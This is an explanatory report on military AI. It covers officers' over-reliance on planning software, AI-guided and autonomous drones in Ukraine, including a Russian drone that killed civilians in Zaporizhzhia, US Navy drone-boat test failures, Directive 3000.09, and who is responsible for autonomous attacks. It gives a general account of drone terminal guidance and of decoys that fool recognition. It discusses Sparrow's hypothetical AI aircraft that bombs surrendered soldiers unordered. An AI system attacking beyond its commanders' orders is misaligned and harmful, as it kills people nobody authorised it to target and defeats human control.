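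The evidence that planning software will make officers lose this skill is mostly indirect. Defense One (2026) reports Wharton business school research in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results. They relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". The people studied still had the tool. To show a loss of skill, researchers would have to take it away and test whether its users did worse than people who had never had it.

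The experience of weapon crews, whose attention fades because they have so little to do, applies only partly to staff officers. An officer using planning software is still busy and may even handle more plans than before. The risk is that the officer stops producing ideas. The Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* calls this "minotaur drift", in which a tool meant to support human thinking begins to direct it. The name refers to a team with a machine for a head and people for a body. The article rules out this arrangement in strategy and accepts it in lower-level planning only if commanders have deliberately chosen it.

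Some of what officers lose by relying on AI may not be worth keeping. An expert quoted by Defense One worries that AI discourages experienced analysts from using the gut feelings that help them spot rare exceptions. Gerras and Hill would reply that gut feelings are least reliable in unusual situations. Both could be right if intuition helps people notice a possible problem but not judge whether it is real. In that case, an officer's hunch should be enough to start a check but not to overrule the software.

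Direct evidence will also be slow to arrive. An American officer typically takes command of a battalion after about 17 years of service. If lieutenants who joined in 2026 learn less because software writes their plans, the effect on battalion commanders will not be visible until around 2043. By then, few of the officers who could teach planning without software will still be serving.

The same software could make officers better planners. Large exercises are expensive and infrequent, but a trainee with a planning tool could write a plan in 16 minutes, compare it with ten alternatives, and start again. Trainees would get the practice and quick feedback that Gerras and Hill say war lacks, though they would also learn whatever the simulation gets wrong. Writing a plan before seeing the software's makes trainees think about the problem, when they might otherwise only edit the software's plan.

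A headquarters could keep up this practice without losing much time. If staff planned one operation in ten by hand, taking 19 minutes, and software planned the other nine in a minute each, the average would be 2.8 minutes, which preserves nine-tenths of the time saved by using software for every plan. Staff could still plan if the system failed, and the headquarters could regularly check whether their planning was getting worse.

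Junior staff jobs also show who is good at command, and practice would not replace that function. If a force will need ten battalion commanders and has 100 junior staff officers, it can promote the best tenth. If software lets it cut those posts to 20, it will have to promote half.

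## Drones in Ukraine and drone boats off California: machines left to act alone

A staff officer can read a computer's plan before anyone acts on it, but the pilot of an attack drone may not get the chance to step in. Jamming can cut the radio link seconds before impact, and the drone then either finishes the attack by itself or misses. Ukraine and Russia have responded by letting software do more of the flying. The US Navy wants boats that sail without crews, but its tests off California in 2025 went wrong even with no enemy involved.

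### What a drone can do by itself

Many attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by live video from the drone's camera. Ukrainian forces used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Software can now help at several points in a flight:

1. On the way to the target, the drone can find its position without satellite signals. Its camera films the ground, and software matches landmarks with pictures of the terrain that someone loaded before launch.
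2. Once the pilot has picked a target on the screen, the software stores its appearance and keeps track of it, even if it moves.
3. Over the last few hundred metres, the software steers the drone into the target. Engineers call this terminal guidance, or the "last mile".

The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a terminal guidance module, the TFL-1. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports that the module costs about $70 and flies the drone for the last 500 metres, where jamming is worst. This takes 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. A pilot still selects the target and starts the mission, so a drone with this module is not an autonomous weapon, even though nobody may be able to call it back during those final seconds.

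Interceptors, which ram other drones in the air, divide the work in a similar way. The Lowdown Blog (2026) describes a test against a decoy of the Shahed, a long-range attack drone that Russia first obtained from Iran. The software detected the decoy long before the pilot could have and marked it with a green square. The pilot flew closer until its shape was clear, ordered the software to follow it and let go of the controls. When the interceptor was near enough, the pilot pressed a button to attack. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said one company had automated 95 percent of the interception process. The pilot in the test did little of the flying, but still identified the object and decided to destroy it.

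### Hit rates when a pilot chooses the target

In 2024, before automatic guidance became common, 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets, according to a study by RUSI, a British defence think tank, cited in the Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. One unit hit its targets with its first ten launches, according to a Le Monde article relayed by RBC-Ukraine.

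| Who reported it | Hit rate without automatic guidance | Hit rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| RUSI, for 2024 | At most 20–40% | Not given |
| CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| DroneXL, one brigade | 20% | 80% |
| RBC-Ukraine, one unit | Not given | 10 out of 10 |

If these figures are even roughly right, the module is well worth its price. Suppose a drone costs $500 and hits 20 percent of the time, so each hit costs $2,500. Adding a $70 module that raises the hit rate to 80 percent would cut that to about $710.

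The figures may overstate how well the technology works. Much of the evidence comes from its makers or from units trying it out, and ten hits in ten launches would not be surprising even if the true rate were 75 percent. But the estimates agree fairly well, and the improvement is easy to explain, since even a skilled pilot will usually miss a truck if the video feed cuts out 300 metres away from it.

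The hit rate measures only whether the drone struck what the pilot had picked, so it would stay at 80 percent even if the pilot picked the wrong vehicle every time. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* quotes a pilot who struck what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away and said this would have been impossible without the software. The software got the drone to the vehicle, but the pilot had judged it to be a Russian tank. The statistics are therefore good evidence for automating the last seconds of a flight, but provide almost none about whether a machine could choose the target.

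### What has changed since June 2025

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) found that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale. One Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested automatic guidance for almost two years called it "raw". The cameras on first-person-view (FPV) drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away, and the drones struggled to follow moving ones. Both armies were putting more effort into drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam.

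The institute's judgment no longer holds for terminal guidance. Trench Art reports that AI guidance spread widely among short-range FPV drones in 2025 and among fixed-wing, medium-range drones in 2026. An April 2026 AP interview with the head of Ukraine's military AI centre says many newer systems are built to stay locked on a target under heavy jamming. Target recognition has improved too. A soldier quoted in Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* said the software can pick out a target a kilometre away that the pilot may not see.

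Software that chooses the target is still much rarer, but both sides have used it in combat. In its 2025 assessment, the institute described a Russian drone that reportedly found, classified and selected targets without an operator's approval. Russia was launching 30 to 50 of them a day in test groups of two to six. For comparison, Ukraine used more than 6,500 drones of all kinds a day that year.

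Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, who owns a drone company, told New Scientist in 2026 that his drones had hunted and killed Russian soldiers with no human direction in an even earlier trial, held in Ukraine two years before. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the trial near the town of Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024 and treats it as unconfirmed. According to AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, the company has not repeated it.

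Some drones now fall between these categories. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* describes the Bumblebee, from a company backed by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, which can finish an attack after losing contact with its pilot. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) adds that it can pick out a particular target from a database and works with or without a pilot. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* recounts an early, narrow case of self-tasking in 2025, when three Ukrainian drones flying together reportedly decided among themselves when to strike a Russian position.

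McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, judged in September that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands could plausibly be operating within a few years. That seems a fair description of late 2026.

### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone called a Molniya flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall nearby and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station, where it chose its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks. An analyst at CSIS called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with this kind of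 targeting system killing civilians.

There is good evidence that nobody was flying the drone. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas, and that none of the roughly six in the group was transmitting. In the wreckage, investigators found a small Nvidia computer containing unencrypted pictures of terrain and code that indicated what the system had been trained to attack. Nvidia confirmed that the Times's photographs showed its product, which it does not sell in Russia but is widely available from resellers. The analysis of the code comes from Ukrainian officials, and the photographs show other drones from the same series of attacks.

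The table compares this attack with an ordinary AI-assisted one and with Kokhanovskyy's test.

| Decision or task | Usual AI-assisted drone | Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Test near Chasiv Yar, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the area | Person | Person | Person |
| Choose what to hit there | Person | Machine | Machine |
| Steer the last stretch | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Call off the attack | Person, until the link fails | Nobody | Nobody |

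Most of the blame for the deaths belongs to whoever chose a petrol station for the test. As far as anyone knows, the software was heading for the kind of object its makers had trained it to hit, and had not mistaken civilians for soldiers. It failed to fly around a building, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). A skilled pilot might have avoided the wall, but with the same orders would then have blown up a propane tank at the station, perhaps killing more people.

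It is unclear how widely Russia uses the system. Ukrainian officials told the Times that Russia had been testing it in Zaporizhzhia since May. Three days before the fatal strike, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (Kostenko, 2026) reported a Ukrainian expert's view that Russia was already using it there in large numbers. Meduza reports that Ukraine is running its own trials in Crimea, with no known deaths.

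### Limits that better software may remove

Target recognition fails when camouflage netting makes a gun look like a bush or when a wooden decoy passes for a gun. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle but swerved into a heap of debris at the last moment. The Institute for the Study of War found no footage of Lancets going after camouflaged targets.

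Simple tracking software follows a target by looking for a matching patch of the picture, so a passing shadow can make it follow the wrong patch. Programmers are already reducing this kind of error, and DroneXL attributes the brigade's improved hit rate to software that could follow a vehicle through shadows and tree cover.

Decoys will be harder to overcome because an enemy keeps improving them. If half the objects that drones attack are dummies, a hit rate of 80 percent means that only 40 percent of drones hit anything real. Cameras that detect heat would expose a cold wooden gun, but an enemy could fool them by putting a stove in it. Human pilots fall for decoys too, so a fair test would show pilots and software the same dummies and count the mistakes each makes. Software has one disadvantage, which is that an enemy who discovers which dummy fools it can build a thousand of them and expect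 every drone with that software to make the same mistake.

Scenes unlike the training data cause a different problem. Maven's software had trouble with snow in Ukraine in 2022, and a drone could have the same trouble with a homemade cage over a tank. A specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute told Kramer that the Zaporizhzhia drone had trained in virtual reality, where programmers decide where buildings stand. CSIS says developers need a constant supply of new data. Sizov (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, reports that one American company has added more than 500,000 hours of real drone footage from Ukraine, shot in varied weather and terrain, to its library.

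Limits of this sort can disappear quickly. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that the drones could not yet hit moving trucks. In the later trial that RBC-Ukraine describes, a soldier said the TFL-1 module could track a moving target from 400 metres. Within a few years, software's inability to recognise things will probably no longer be a reason to keep pilots.

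### Information the drone does not have

Ukraine and Russia both use Soviet-designed tanks, capture each other's vehicles and build drones from many of the same parts. Even a perfect recognition program could identify a tank's exact model but not which side was using it. Suppose there are 100 tanks of one model in an area, 95 Russian and five Ukrainian, with no visible markings. A Ukrainian drone that picks one at random has a one in 20 chance of attacking its own side. Better cameras and software would not reduce that risk, because the tanks look the same.

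Knowing where friendly forces are would help a drone avoid hitting them. Ukraine's Delta system puts reports from drones, satellites and troops on a shared map, and drone operators use one of its applications to plan missions and avoid friendly fire. The Institute for the Study of War says Russia would need something similar before its AI drones could learn to avoid friendly ones. But a drone that has lost its radio link has only the map it carried at launch, and a friendly platoon may have moved since then.

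Russian engineers tried a simpler method with their test swarm. They painted the drones' wings different colours so that the drones could recognise each other. This works for a group that launches together, but it doesn't help a tank crew that no one has told about the paint, and an enemy can copy the colours.

Some Ukrainians don't want drones to choose targets, partly because they fear friendly fire, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. Drone makers are divided. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, said in BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that a computer-guided system can notice a target sooner and move more nimbly than a person. Other Ukrainian developers told the BBC they were cautious about relying entirely on AI.

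Kokhanovskyy's test avoided the problem because people chose an area in advance where they believed everyone was a Russian soldier, and the drones attacked whatever they found there. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. That belief may well be right on an active front line, but the drones could also attack a lost Ukrainian patrol, a resident who came back for a dog, or a Russian soldier who was surrendering.

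CSIS's paper opens by quoting a captured Russian who saw only drones until the moment of surrender. A person watching a drone's video can accept a surrender, but a drone programmed to hit everything, with no link to an operator, can't do so unless its makers have trained it to recognise one. Even then, it has no way to take a prisoner.

The same difficulty is greater with civilians, because whether someone is a lawful target often depends on what they are doing. Software may learn to tell a school bus from an armoured carrier, but a man loading boxes into a van looks much the same whether he is delivering bread or ammunition. An officer with informants or an hour of earlier video may know which it is, while the drone has only a few seconds of video from above. A pilot who has just found the van knows little more than the drone, so removing the pilot would lose less information than removing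 the staff who had been watching the street.

Kramer reports an argument for AI weapons on this ground. An ordinary shell or unguided bomb falls without detecting what is underneath, while a drone with a camera can at least check before it strikes. This is a good argument against shells but a much weaker one against piloted drones. It also assumes that programmers will teach the drone what to avoid as well as what to hit, but the description of the code from Zaporizhzhia mentions only things to attack.

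### When the goal changes after launch

A drone with terminal guidance needs its pilot until about 18 seconds before impact. The Institute for the Study of War described a Russian swarm drone with a range of up to 80 kilometres. Flying that far at 100 kilometres an hour would take 48 minutes, which leaves much more time for the situation to change.

Suppose that something happens on average once every ten hours that would make an officer call off a given attack, such as friendly troops arriving or civilians taking shelter at the target. If these events come at random, the chance of at least one during a flight of *t* hours is

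1 − *e*^(−*t*/10).

The chance that an order's purpose lapses before the flight ends is about 0.05 percent, or one flight in 2,000, over the last 18 seconds, and 7.7 percent, or one in 13, over 48 minutes. The rate behind these figures is invented, but at any low rate the chance is about 150 times as high for the longer flight.

Software could spot some of these changes from the air, but no advance in recognition will enable it to detect that a ceasefire began ten minutes ago. A commander who sends autonomous drones on long flights therefore has to expect a few attacks to come too late to make sense. A force can reduce the number by limiting how far its drones fly alone, or by programming them to abort after a set time.

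A fibre-optic cable keeps the pilot in contact with the drone throughout the flight, so an army can overcome jamming without making its drones autonomous. But the drone can fly only as far from the pilot as the cable reaches. Kramer notes that pilots have become prime targets in Ukraine. This gives their commanders a strong reason to want drones that don't need pilots.

### The Navy's drone boats

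Drones in Ukraine show what can go wrong when an enemy tries to deceive a machine. In the US Navy's 2025 tests off California, drone boats had problems with each other and with the people looking after them, even though no enemy was present.

In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch 30 uncrewed boats that relied on Lattice, software made by the American weapons company Anduril. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) revealed the failure that November. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, citing the article, says the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, which left them dead in the water and a danger to other vessels. Personnel worked through the night and were still towing boats to shore at 9 a.m. TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports* says more than a dozen boats failed.

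On 23 June a support boat was towing another uncrewed vessel, built by BlackSea Technologies, out of Channel Islands Harbor when the vessel suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat. Its captain went into the water. DefenseScoop, which first reported the accident, wrote that the Navy ended the test early and called for urgent help from the Coast Guard and the harbour patrol. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical treatment. Marine Link reports that the uncrewed vessel was towing the support boat, but DefenseScoop and *US Navy's Drone Program Could Use Ukrainian Help*, a copy of a Reuters story, both report that the uncrewed vessel was the one being towed.

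A few weeks later, in July, a drone boat stalled during another Navy test. While officials hurried to fix a software glitch, a second boat struck it on the starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the sea. Jeans revealed the collision for Reuters in August and reported that BlackSea had built one of the boats and its competitor Saronic the other. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the moving boat approaching at high speed and hitting a wave just before the impact.

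The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea all declined to comment to Reuters. The Navy told the Wall Street Journal that it had handled the May exercise safely, but in a routine follow-up report, four of its sailors warned of safety violations and possible loss of life. The report also accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military. The Journal's headline appears to quote Anduril's response that it fails a lot. That is a reasonable attitude to early tests, provided that the failures don't endanger anyone, including people towing the boats.

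A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the capsizing and the collision both came from a mix of software failures and human mistakes, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. Crewed ships also collide. In 2017, two US destroyers struck merchant ships in separate accidents, and 17 sailors died. Nobody died in the drone boat tests, partly because the boats were uncrewed.

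### One fault in many machines

More than a dozen of the 30 boats stopped during the same test, so the failures must have shared a cause. If each boat had an independent 10 percent chance of failing, which would be a poor rate for any boat, the chance of 13 or more failing together would be about one in 430,000. The cause could have been a software flaw or a bad command sent to all of them, but it is unclear from the published accounts which.

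Shared faults make an average failure rate misleading. The table compares two imaginary forces of 100 drones. In one, each drone independently has a 2 percent chance of failing on a mission. In the other, there is a 2 percent chance that a single fault disables all of them.

| | Separate faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number lost per mission | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of losing at least 10 | About 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 50 |
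| Chance of losing all 100 | Practically zero | 1 in 50 |

A commander can make up for failures in the first force by sending two extra drones, but this doesn't help the second force because the extra drones have the same fault. Testing one drone at a time would give both forces the same score. An enemy who worked out how to trigger the shared fault could also make it happen far more often than one time in 50.

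Officers who train with the same drills also share faults, as the Patriot crews of 2003 did. But people differ more than copies of a program do, and some of those crews held their fire when others did not. Comparing average error rates leaves out this advantage of human decision-makers.

A force could get some of the same protection by buying from several companies, so that no single fault stops everything. The July collision shows the drawback of mixing suppliers. A sailor on watch can easily avoid a motionless boat, but software has to rely on its own boat's sensors or on a report from the other boat that it has stopped, sent in a format that a competitor's program can read. The more kinds of software a fleet contains, the more connections between programs somebody has to test.

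### Stopping safely, and who does the recovery

Idling is a cautious response when a boat receives a command it can't accept. Continuing at full speed with faulty instructions would be worse, as the incident with the support boat showed. But stopping is only safe where nothing else is moving. In May the idle boats became obstacles for other vessels, and in July a stalled boat was in another's path. In a battle, a dozen motionless boats would also be easy targets.

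The same choice arises when a drone loses its link. It can land, fly home, circle or attack, and each can be dangerous. Landing may hand the drone to the enemy, and flying home may bring an armed aircraft towards troops who are not expecting it. A designer can't pick one response that suits every situation, so somebody has to choose one for each mission.

Recovery also puts people back in places the machines were supposed to remove them from. Sailors spent a night towing boats because the software could not bring them in, and the captain who ended up in the harbour was there only to help an uncrewed boat. The risk extends beyond boats. TechCrunch, again relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that a test of Anduril's Anvil, a system for stopping drones, started a 22-acre fire in Oregon that August. An uncrewed force will look smaller than it is if the headcount leaves out the crews who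 tow, disarm and repair its machines.

Early failures do not show that the technology will stay unreliable. Ukrainian soldiers stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 after some crashed and others missed, but other companies' guidance modules later performed well in the same war. Lattice has also succeeded in a Navy exercise since the failed launch. In Lanternfish, held in 2026, it combined sonar tracks of uncrewed submarines with other information to give Navy operators a live picture of everything moving in the area, according to Naval News' *Ultra Maritime, Anduril Track UUV Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise*. Its task there was to detect vehicles and alert people to them, which is much easier than commanding 30 boats at once.

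## The US directive on autonomous weapons: who answers for an attack

No pilot picked the target in Zaporizhzhia, and no officer approved it before the drone exploded. An American drone of that kind would come under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which was issued in 2012 and last known to be revised in 2023. A former official whose office rewrote the directive says in War on the Rocks that the original was the world's first policy on autonomous weapons, and recalls that people misread it. Advocacy groups seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside the Pentagon believed the directive prohibited them.

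It prohibits no type of weapon. As Lawfare explains, it sets out which weapons need an extra review before the military can develop them.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon in the usual way, as one that chooses and attacks targets by itself once activated, even if an operator can override it.

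A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of them, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but "any tank of this model" is not. A homing missile that finds its target after launch also counts as semi-autonomous if its users follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when the seeker switches on. The category therefore depends partly on how people use a weapon, and the same missile could count as autonomous if a crew fired it into an area without first selecting a target.

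The table applies these definitions to systems like those in the earlier cases, as if US forces used all of them. The classifications are inferred from the directive's text.

| System | Category | Extra review by senior officials? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that steers itself into a vehicle its pilot picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Patriot in automatic mode, defending a base while its crew watches | Autonomous, supervised | No, exempt as local defence |
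| Harpy, searching an area for any enemy radar | Autonomous | Yes |
| Maven, recommending targets to a commander | Semi-autonomous if part of a weapon system, otherwise outside the directive | No |

The last row matters most for the 2026 war. The directive covers weapons, but at Minab the missiles apparently worked as intended while the process that chose the target failed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system, which would open target selection to review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, agrees that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, but thinks an update would be enough.

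### Human judgment without approval of each attack

The directive's central rule requires a weapon's design to let the people who use it exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and the Arms Control Association noted in 2023 that the revision had left the phrase as vague as before.

The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. Nor does it require every autonomous weapon to be supervised, since it treats supervised weapons as only one kind of autonomous weapon. A commander who decides where a weapon may go, what it may hit and how long it may operate could be exercising an appropriate level of judgment, even if nobody can communicate with the weapon after launch.

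The directive requires a weapon to finish its attack within a time and area that match its users' intentions, or else to stop or get further instructions. This makes a drone less likely to act on an outdated order, but a ceasefire can still begin while the drone is within those limits. The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A drone with no radio link could presumably meet that requirement only by shutting itself down.

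### How a weapon gets approved

A new autonomous weapon that needs the full review goes through these steps:

1. Before formal development, three officials have to agree: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, limits attacks in time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Lawyers carry out a preliminary review.
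2. Engineers and testers try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts to it. They look for behaviour that nobody anticipated, and they have to show that programmers can correct the software quickly.
3. Before the military puts the weapon into use, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman review it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. They check the test results, the training and a full legal review. Operators must be able to understand the controls and see what state the system is in.
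4. The force monitors the weapon in service. Changes to the software require new tests, and a substantial change in the algorithms, mission, targets or surroundings requires a new review.

If the Army had applied the directive's rules on controls and training to Patriot before 2003, they would have addressed several of the system's problems, including the launcher firing when its crew readied it.

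But a weapon like Patriot is largely exempt from the senior review. The exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones against equipment such as incoming missiles, when attacks are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. This makes sense when a missile is 45 seconds from hitting a ship, but the exemption also covers the type of weapon with the best-documented record of killing friendly aircrew. Exempt weapons must still pass the tests and a legal review.

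The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", but not the testing. The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed drones. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive also doesn't bind the CIA, which has used armed drones. The group wants the Pentagon to grant few waivers and be open about its reviews.

The Pentagon has not been open about its senior reviews of autonomous weapons. In 2019, seven years after the directive came into force, it told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed one. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked again, a spokesperson said the department could not comment on any particular weapon. The public therefore can't tell how strict the review is, or whether it has ever stopped a weapon. The Pentagon's record with its broader AI guidelines is not encouraging. *The Pentagon's guidelines for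 "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by Congress's watchdog in which officials said AI projects, including weapons, did not always closely follow the guidelines.

### Did the directive change in 2026?

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. As of early December, no revised text appears to be public, so the 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can examine.

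Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the speed. In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that a new version of the directive could put American troops and allies at risk if it shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and whether enemies might deliberately cause an accident with an American autonomous weapon so that allies would stop letting US forces use their bases and airspace (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). A weapon's measured error rate would not cover that second risk, because testers can measure how often a weapon goes wrong by chance but not how often someone will succeed in making it go wrong.

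Congress may also put some of the rules into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. The draft would make the existing review a legal requirement and add several new requirements, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). People would have to be able to supervise the weapons, intervene and take manual control, and the weapons would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. A central repository would hold records of failures and near misses. The draft would also ban autonomous systems from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

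The rule on intervention would go well beyond the current directive. Depending on how the Pentagon interpreted it, the rule could prohibit drones that keep flying on their own after jamming cuts their link, an ability that is one of the main military reasons for wanting autonomy. Yet the same draft directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The office that would have to test the weapons also faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

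### The responsibility gap

Rules about review and testing leave open who is to blame when an approved weapon kills the wrong people. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that sometimes nobody would be. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The weapon has not malfunctioned, and nobody ordered the attack. The argument then runs as follows:

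1. Waging war justly requires that it be possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes. Sparrow regards this as a minimum of respect for the people killed.
2. The candidates are the weapon's designers, the commander who sent it, and the weapon itself.
3. Blaming the designers is unfair. If they warned that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, its users accepted that risk. A weapon that learns from experience may also act in ways that its designers neither intended nor could predict.
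4. Blaming the commander is unfair, because the commander's orders did not determine which target the weapon chose.
5. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
6. Nobody is therefore responsible, and it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for a commander to fully control but not independent enough to be fairly held responsible.

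Sparrow's argument concerns machines with far more freedom than the weapons in use today. People built the Harpy to attack radars, and operators sent the Zaporizhzhia drone to a petrol station, so in both cases it is fairly clear where to start looking for someone to blame. But language models can now plan and revise their own tasks, and a system that divides a broad goal into many attacks comes closer to the machines Sparrow had in mind.

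### The commander who sends the weapon

The fourth premise is the easiest to attack. A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do still chooses whether to release it among people it may not recognise. An officer who fires artillery at a village without looking is responsible for the deaths, even though the shells could have landed anywhere. On this view, unpredictability is a reason not to use the weapon, and ignoring that reason increases the commander's blame.

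The comparison with child soldiers partly supports this reply. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children and using them in combat. The children's limited responsibility did not excuse him. But he was convicted of using the children, not of each killing they committed. A commander might similarly be guilty of launching a weapon recklessly but not of the particular deaths that followed.

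Responsibility is harder to assign when a weapon has passed its tests but still makes a rare mistake. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one in 1,000 of its attacks is on a wrong target. An officer who orders ten attacks has about a 1 percent chance of causing such a mistake and can reasonably expect not to. A force that orders 10,000 attacks should expect about ten mistakes. None of the officers was careless, but the mistakes were predictable to whoever accepted the error rate for the whole force. Under Directive 3000.09, those people would normally include the three officials who approve the weapon before it enters service.

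So somebody made a decision that led to those deaths, but they may not deserve blame for it. If the alternative was a human crew that would have made 20 mistakes, approving the weapon was arguably right. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept this in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They dispute Sparrow's first premise and argue that what matters is whether a weapon distributes the risks of war fairly. People already think this way about bridges, which engineers build to a standard that makes collapse very rare but not impossible. Civilians in a war zone, though, did not agree to the standard for the weapon and benefit little from its use.

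### Designers and states

Sparrow's third premise holds only if the designers disclosed the weapon's faults. If they hid a known fault or skipped an obvious test, they are negligent, and the user did not knowingly accept the risk. The Aegis software on USS Gettysburg may be an example, because the crew reportedly did not know that it could trap messages identifying friendly aircraft.

Moral blame of this kind rarely leads to a legal remedy in the United States. After USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the victims sued the US government and companies involved in making Aegis. An appeals court rejected both sets of claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) because American law shields the government, and in this case its suppliers, from claims over wartime combat. The relatives could not get a court to examine whether the displays had been badly designed.

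A state can be held responsible for an attack even when no individual is. Under international law, it is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether a soldier or a program selected the target. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when a US warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, without admitting legal liability. State responsibility is a good way to compensate people, but it only works if the state accepts it or a court can compel it to. It also doesn't hold any individual accountable, so an official who approved a dangerous weapon could stay in the job while taxpayers paid the compensation.

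Crootof, the legal scholar who wrote about Minab, proposed a stronger version in *War Torts* (2016), under which states would have to pay for serious violations by their autonomous weapons even if no person was at fault. That would close the gap in compensation for victims and give armed forces a financial reason to buy weapons that make fewer mistakes. It would not satisfy Sparrow, whose first premise is about responsibility for killing rather than compensation.

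### Why command responsibility doesn't fit machines

Military law already has a doctrine for commanders who did not order a crime. After the Second World War, an American military commission condemned General Tomoyuki Yamashita for failing to control Japanese troops who had committed atrocities in the Philippines. The modern version, in Article 28 of the statute of the International Criminal Court, makes a commander criminally responsible when:

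- forces under the commander's effective control commit a crime, because the commander failed to control them properly;
- the commander knew about it, or should have known;
- the commander failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the crime or to have it investigated and punished.

The United States is not a party to the statute, but its own law recognises a similar responsibility.

The doctrine of command responsibility was written for human subordinates, and its first condition is that a subordinate committed a crime. A war crime generally requires intent or knowledge, and a drone has neither in the legal sense. Without a crime by the drone, its commander cannot have failed to prevent one. The commander's duty to punish also makes no sense when the subordinate is a machine.

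A prosecutor could still charge the commander directly. Someone who deliberately sends a drone to kill civilians is guilty of that attack, just as if they had used a rifle. Careless commanders are harder to prosecute, because the international crime of attacking civilians requires more than carelessness. Legislators could adapt the old doctrine by making commanders responsible if they leave a weapon in service after learning, or having good reason to know, that it was attacking unlawful targets. Instead of punishing a subordinate, the commander would have to withdraw the weapon and report the fault. The repository in the Senate draft would make this rule easier to enforce, because commanders could not easily claim ignorance of failures already on file.

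### The person nearest the machine

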